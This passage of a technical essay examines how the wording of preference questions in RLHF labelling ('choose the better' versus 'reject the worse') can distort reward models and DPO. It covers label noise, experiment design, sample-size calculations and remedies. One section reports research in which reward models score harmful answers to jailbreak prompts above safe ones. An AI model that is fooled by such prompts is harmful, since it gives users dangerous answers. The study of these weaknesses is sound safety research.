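Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces a response's score with β times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since training began. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that if DPO and training through a reward model use the same β and both reach their optimum, they produce the same assistant, even when raters' preferences differ. Switching to DPO therefore doesn't resolve contradictory labels. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), DPO steadily widened the margins for majority preferences, while the margins for minority preferences stayed negative and got worse. Those groups held different opinions, but the same could happen to labels from the less common question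 if the compatibility hypothesis is right.

### Several responses to the same prompt

Even accentuation can change a ranking if the question varies from pair to pair. Suppose response A is better than C by 1 point and B is better than C by 0.8. Raters compare A with C under the rejecting question and B with C under the choosing question. The table's multipliers (0.6 for rejecting and 1.2 for choosing) change the gaps to 0.60 and 0.96, so the model ranks B above A.

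Assigning questions to pairs at random prevents this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, which includes the question the rater was asked. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fit to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another response. Under accentuation, a better response is more likely than a worse one to beat any given rival, whichever question raters answer, so random assignment leaves the ranking intact. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. Real reward models are trained on only a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalise from it (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026).

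Random assignment doesn't protect the ranking under compatibility. Shirali and colleagues show that when preferences differ, the Borda ranking can depend on which other responses are in the data, no matter how many labels there are. In one example, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher.

The same can happen in the compatibility example. Suppose the third response is a bare refusal, with far fewer good and bad features than the plain response. People who choose almost never pick it, but people who reject find it as good as the plain response and better than the enriched one. With suitable numbers, the plain response beats the refusal in 74% of the pooled labels, and the enriched response beats it in only 70%. If slightly more than half of the responses in the data were refusals like this, the plain response would get a higher score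 than the enriched one, even though the enriched one wins when the two are compared directly.

### How much noise can a reward model absorb?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" responses in a random share of Anthropic's comparisons and trained reward models on the altered data. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters required 33%.

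If half of the labels came from the rejecting question and a quarter of those raters misread it, one label in eight would be wrong. A quarter is the share of raters who would have to misread the question to halve people's preferences, as seemed to happen in the 2021 rerun of Shafir's problems. An error rate of one in eight is below both of Wu's halving points, so it should weaken a reward model without ruining it.

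A developer could easily miss the damage. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model's accuracy at predicting which response won fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random response, and at 50% the improvement was zero. Yet the scores the corrupted models gave their picks kept rising as the number of responses increased.

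Researchers disagree about which contradictions do the most harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels on the pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models lost nearly everything they had learned, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did little harm. Brocai and Becker reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that errors on close pairs barely affect a ranking, and their simulated judges ranked texts less accurately as more of the judges' errors fell on pairs that were far apart.

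The findings may conflict partly because the errors differ in kind. Brocai and Becker's close-pair errors are random and average out over many comparisons of the same texts. Wu reversed every label in the affected group, so the reward models had no correct labels on those pairs to offset the wrong ones. This still doesn't explain why reversing the clearest pairs did so little harm. If the distinction is right, noisy rejection on close pairs should do fairly little harm, while compatibility could do more because it favours the same kind of response every time.

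### When the question goes with the topic

Anthropic's data always pairs the "more helpful" question with ordinary requests and the "more harmful" question with red-teaming chats. A reward model can learn to score the two kinds of conversation differently, but it can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the topic.

If raters weigh flaws twice as heavily when they answer the "more harmful" question, the model will learn that flaws are twice as bad in dangerous conversations. A developer might want this, but couldn't tell whether it came from the raters' values or the question's wording. If the "more harmful" question instead produces noisier answers, the model will learn smaller reward gaps for dangerous conversations. With gaps of 0.6 there and 1.2 elsewhere, and β at 0.5, training would multiply the odds of the better response by 3.3 in dangerous conversations and by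 11 in ordinary ones. Even if raters cared equally about harmlessness and helpfulness, the assistant would learn harmlessness less firmly, and collecting more data in the same way wouldn't correct this.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested a similar problem, in which the criterion for judging responses, rather than the direction of the question, depends on the topic. They used a version of Anthropic's data with synthetic labels added, so that every pair had both a helpfulness and a harmlessness label. They varied how often the criterion in the training data matched the type of prompt. When it always matched, three kinds of reward model all scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, such as ordinary requests judged for harmlessness. The models' accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches.

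These reward models received the criterion as an input, unlike ordinary reward models. But changing the criterion should affect labels much more than reversing the question, so the 55% isn't an estimate of the effect of wording alone.

Such a model may fail on prompts that disguise a dangerous request as an ordinary one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into answering harmfully. A model trained on both parts of Anthropic's data scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data. They attribute the combined model's failures to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The use of two different questions might have contributed, but these data can't show whether it did.

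### Why finished datasets give little warning

The most direct check is to compute the choose-plus-reject sum, which requires labels from both questions on the same pairs. Existing datasets seldom allow even simpler checks. The widely used ones rarely have the same person rate a response twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two less common datasets instead.

Contradictory labels can still fit the Bradley-Terry model closely, so a good fit doesn't rule them out. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when a Bradley-Terry score can represent a set of preference probabilities, and Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of different Bradley-Terry models isn't itself one. For a single pair, however, some score gap always fits the pooled share exactly. Any misfit shows only across three or more responses, and it can be tiny.

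In the accentuation example, suppose that A is 1 point better than B and B is 1 point better than C. Both pooled gaps are 0.88, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 85.4% of the time. The true pooled rate is 84.3%. Even if we knew both gaps exactly, we would need nearly 9,000 labels comparing A and C for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Good calibration can also hide contradictory labels. If pooled labels favour the enriched response 54.6% of the time, a reward model that predicts 54.6% is perfectly calibrated on them, even though it is wrong about both groups. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on their mixed data were slightly under-confident, but contradictory labels alone wouldn't cause this, because the model fits their average. It is more useful to plot calibration separately for each question, on pairs that raters judged under both.

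Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to look for unrecorded context. Their reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for. A low r² suggests that something outside the text affected the labels. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for Anthropic's helpfulness data, 0.77 for its harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined.

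The drop to 0.53 shows that the method can detect a mixture of criteria. r² is lower for harmlessness than for helpfulness, as we would expect if asking for the more harmful response produced noisier labels. But the two datasets differ in other ways too, so a low r² can indicate a problem but can't show that the question caused it.

### An experiment on the wording

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) comes close to the experiment we need. Participants compared paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each participant was randomly assigned one of three questions: which path they preferred, which had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making. When someone failed the attention or comprehension checks, a replacement judged the same pairs, so the three groups' answers could be compared pair by pair.

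With nine people per group, the wording shifted answers slightly, and only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect. In a second experiment, the wording "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly shifted answers towards a pattern the researchers had not intended. Both experiments changed the criterion rather than reversing the question, but they show that researchers can measure how wording affects both the labels and the rewards learned from them.

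A test of choosing and rejecting should keep the criterion fixed, for example by asking one group which response is more helpful and the other which is less helpful. Both groups should judge the same pairs, and each response should come first equally often under each wording. Each rater should see only one wording and start with practice questions that have obvious answers. The choice must not affect how the conversation continues. The groups should also work at the same times and for the same duration, because if more of the rejecting labels came from tired people, the effect of fatigue would look like noise caused by the rejecting question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a rater's state during annotation might distort labels.

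The researchers should choose pairs for which the two hypotheses predict different results. Before the experiment, people who aren't taking part in it should rate how attractive each response is overall and how strong its good and bad features are. The table gives the predicted sum for four kinds of pairs, using the same weights and multipliers as before. In the last row, one response has more good features than the other, and both have the same number of bad ones.

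| Kind of pair | Sum for | Compatibility | Accentuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched response is more attractive | Enriched response | 129 | 112 |
| Both are equally attractive | Enriched response | 132 | 100 |
| Enriched response is less attractive | Enriched response | 122 | 88 |
| Neither is enriched, but one is better | Better response | 100 | 112 |

Every row except the first can distinguish between the hypotheses. If both are partly right, the second row would show the effect of compatibility alone, and the fourth would show the effect of accentuation alone. If the order of the responses is balanced, position bias alone would leave all four sums at 100.

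A third group could answer a paraphrase of the choosing question, to show how much ordinary rewording changes the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues report that when people rated the harm of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of their ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The extra group would require 50% more labels.

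### How many labels are enough?

Let p be the share who choose a response, q the share who reject it and n the number of labels for each wording. If the labels are independent, the variance of the sum is [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n, or about 0.5 / n when both shares are close to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a sum that exceeds 100% by d, a study needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing it. For a sum of 105, d is 0.05 and n is about 1,570 labels per wording. For a sum of 119, as in Shafir's custody case, about 110 labels per wording are enough. Shafir had about 85 people per group, which gives roughly a 70% chance of a significant result if the true sum was 119. Because d is squared, halving it quadruples the number of labels needed.

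Telling the hypotheses apart can take fewer labels than detecting a small average effect. If the true sums are 112 for attractive enriched responses and 88 for unattractive ones, about 140 labels per wording for each kind of pair would be enough to detect the difference.

Labels from the same rater aren't independent, because some people lean towards long responses or make more mistakes than others. If each rater gives m labels and any two of them have correlation c, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × c. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the required number rises from 1,570 to about 3,100. Recruiting more raters and asking each for fewer labels reduces this factor.

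Reusing the same pairs causes another problem, because the effect of the wording may vary from pair to pair. In the 2021 rerun, the true sums for the seven two-option problems seem to have had a standard deviation of about 12 points, after allowing for sampling error. If AI responses vary as much, a study with 45 pairs couldn't reach an 80% chance of detecting an average sum of 105, however many raters it had. With 100 pairs, it would need about 2,900 labels per wording instead of 1,570. With 1,000 pairs, the number falls almost back to 1,570. Spreading the labels over many pairs is therefore better, unless the researchers want to know the sum for each pair.

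### What labelling projects can do

None of the available remedies has been tested on choosing versus rejecting, so the case for each rests on related evidence.

The simplest remedy is to use one wording for every comparison. This prevents contradictions between questions and keeps the wording from varying with the topic, but any bias in that wording stays in the labels. Asking for the better response seems the safer default, since rejecting was usually noisier than choosing in the experiments on people. The exceptions are red-teaming, where asking for the better response confused Anthropic's raters, and perhaps pairs in which both responses are bad. A project could avoid the confusion in red-teaming by having one person write the prompts and another judge the responses.

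A project can also ask both questions about a random subsample. Ghafouri and colleagues say that even small subsets can be informative, though they don't know how small. This is their answer to critics they expect to object to the cost of such checks. The calculation above gives a rough idea of the size needed. Two groups of 1,570 labels would be about 2% of the 140,000 comparisons behind most of Bai and colleagues' results, and two groups of 2,900 would be about 4%. The subsample only measures the problem, but the result can show that a project doesn't need to pay for remedies.

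With an LLM judge, it is practical to ask both questions about every pair in both orders, which takes four queries per pair instead of one. The developer can then drop pairs with conflicting answers or treat them as ties. Training the judge on reversed questions, as Liu and colleagues did, makes the answers agree but doesn't show which of the conflicting answers was right.

Rating good and bad features separately deals with compatibility more directly. If raters score a response's strengths and its flaws, the developer decides how much flaws should count, instead of leaving that to the question's wording. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues similarly train separate models for helpfulness and harm. They also count a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and a checklist like this makes raters look for the same flaws whatever the final question is. Separate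 ratings require at least two judgments per response or pair, and someone has to defend the weights.

If a project already has labels from both questions, it can include which question was asked in the reward model. Adding a constant for each question has no effect, because it is added to both responses' scores and cancels out of the gap between them. Multiplying the gap by a number that depends on the question works for accentuation. In the example, a multiplier of 0.5 for rejecting turns a gap of 1.20 into the observed 0.60, so both sets of labels fit the same scores. This fails for compatibility, because turning 0.80 into −0.40 requires a negative multiplier.

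A reward model can fit contradictory labels only if it gives a separate score for each question, and the developer then has to decide which score to use. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that giving each criterion its own output made reward models more accurate on mismatched cases. Training the shared part of the model to ignore the type of prompt improved accuracy further. Neither method worked when the topic always determined the criterion, so a project that models the two questions separately needs to ask both about each kind of prompt.

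A developer must also record which question each rater answered. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes research arguing that labels with only two options can mix the preferences of hidden groups in ways that nobody can later separate, and that a third option may help. Without that record, a developer can still train a model that estimates a range of scores for each response, then judge the response by the low end of its range. In one version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, this reduced the share of jailbreaks for which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Using the low end would also penalise enriched responses whenever the two questions produce conflicting labels for them, which a developer may not want.

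The last option is to let raters say that both responses are bad. This would be useful in safety data, where the preferred response is often harmful too. A severity rating would also add information because, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out, Anthropic's data give every comparison equal weight, whether the red-teamer asked about alphabet soup or violent crime. But raters may draw the line for "bad" differently under the two questions, as with "forbid" and "allow". If they can choose this option instead of comparing the responses, the project also loses labels and the choose-plus-reject sum falls. Asking whether both are bad as a separate question after the comparison avoids the lost labels and the lower sum, but adds one click.
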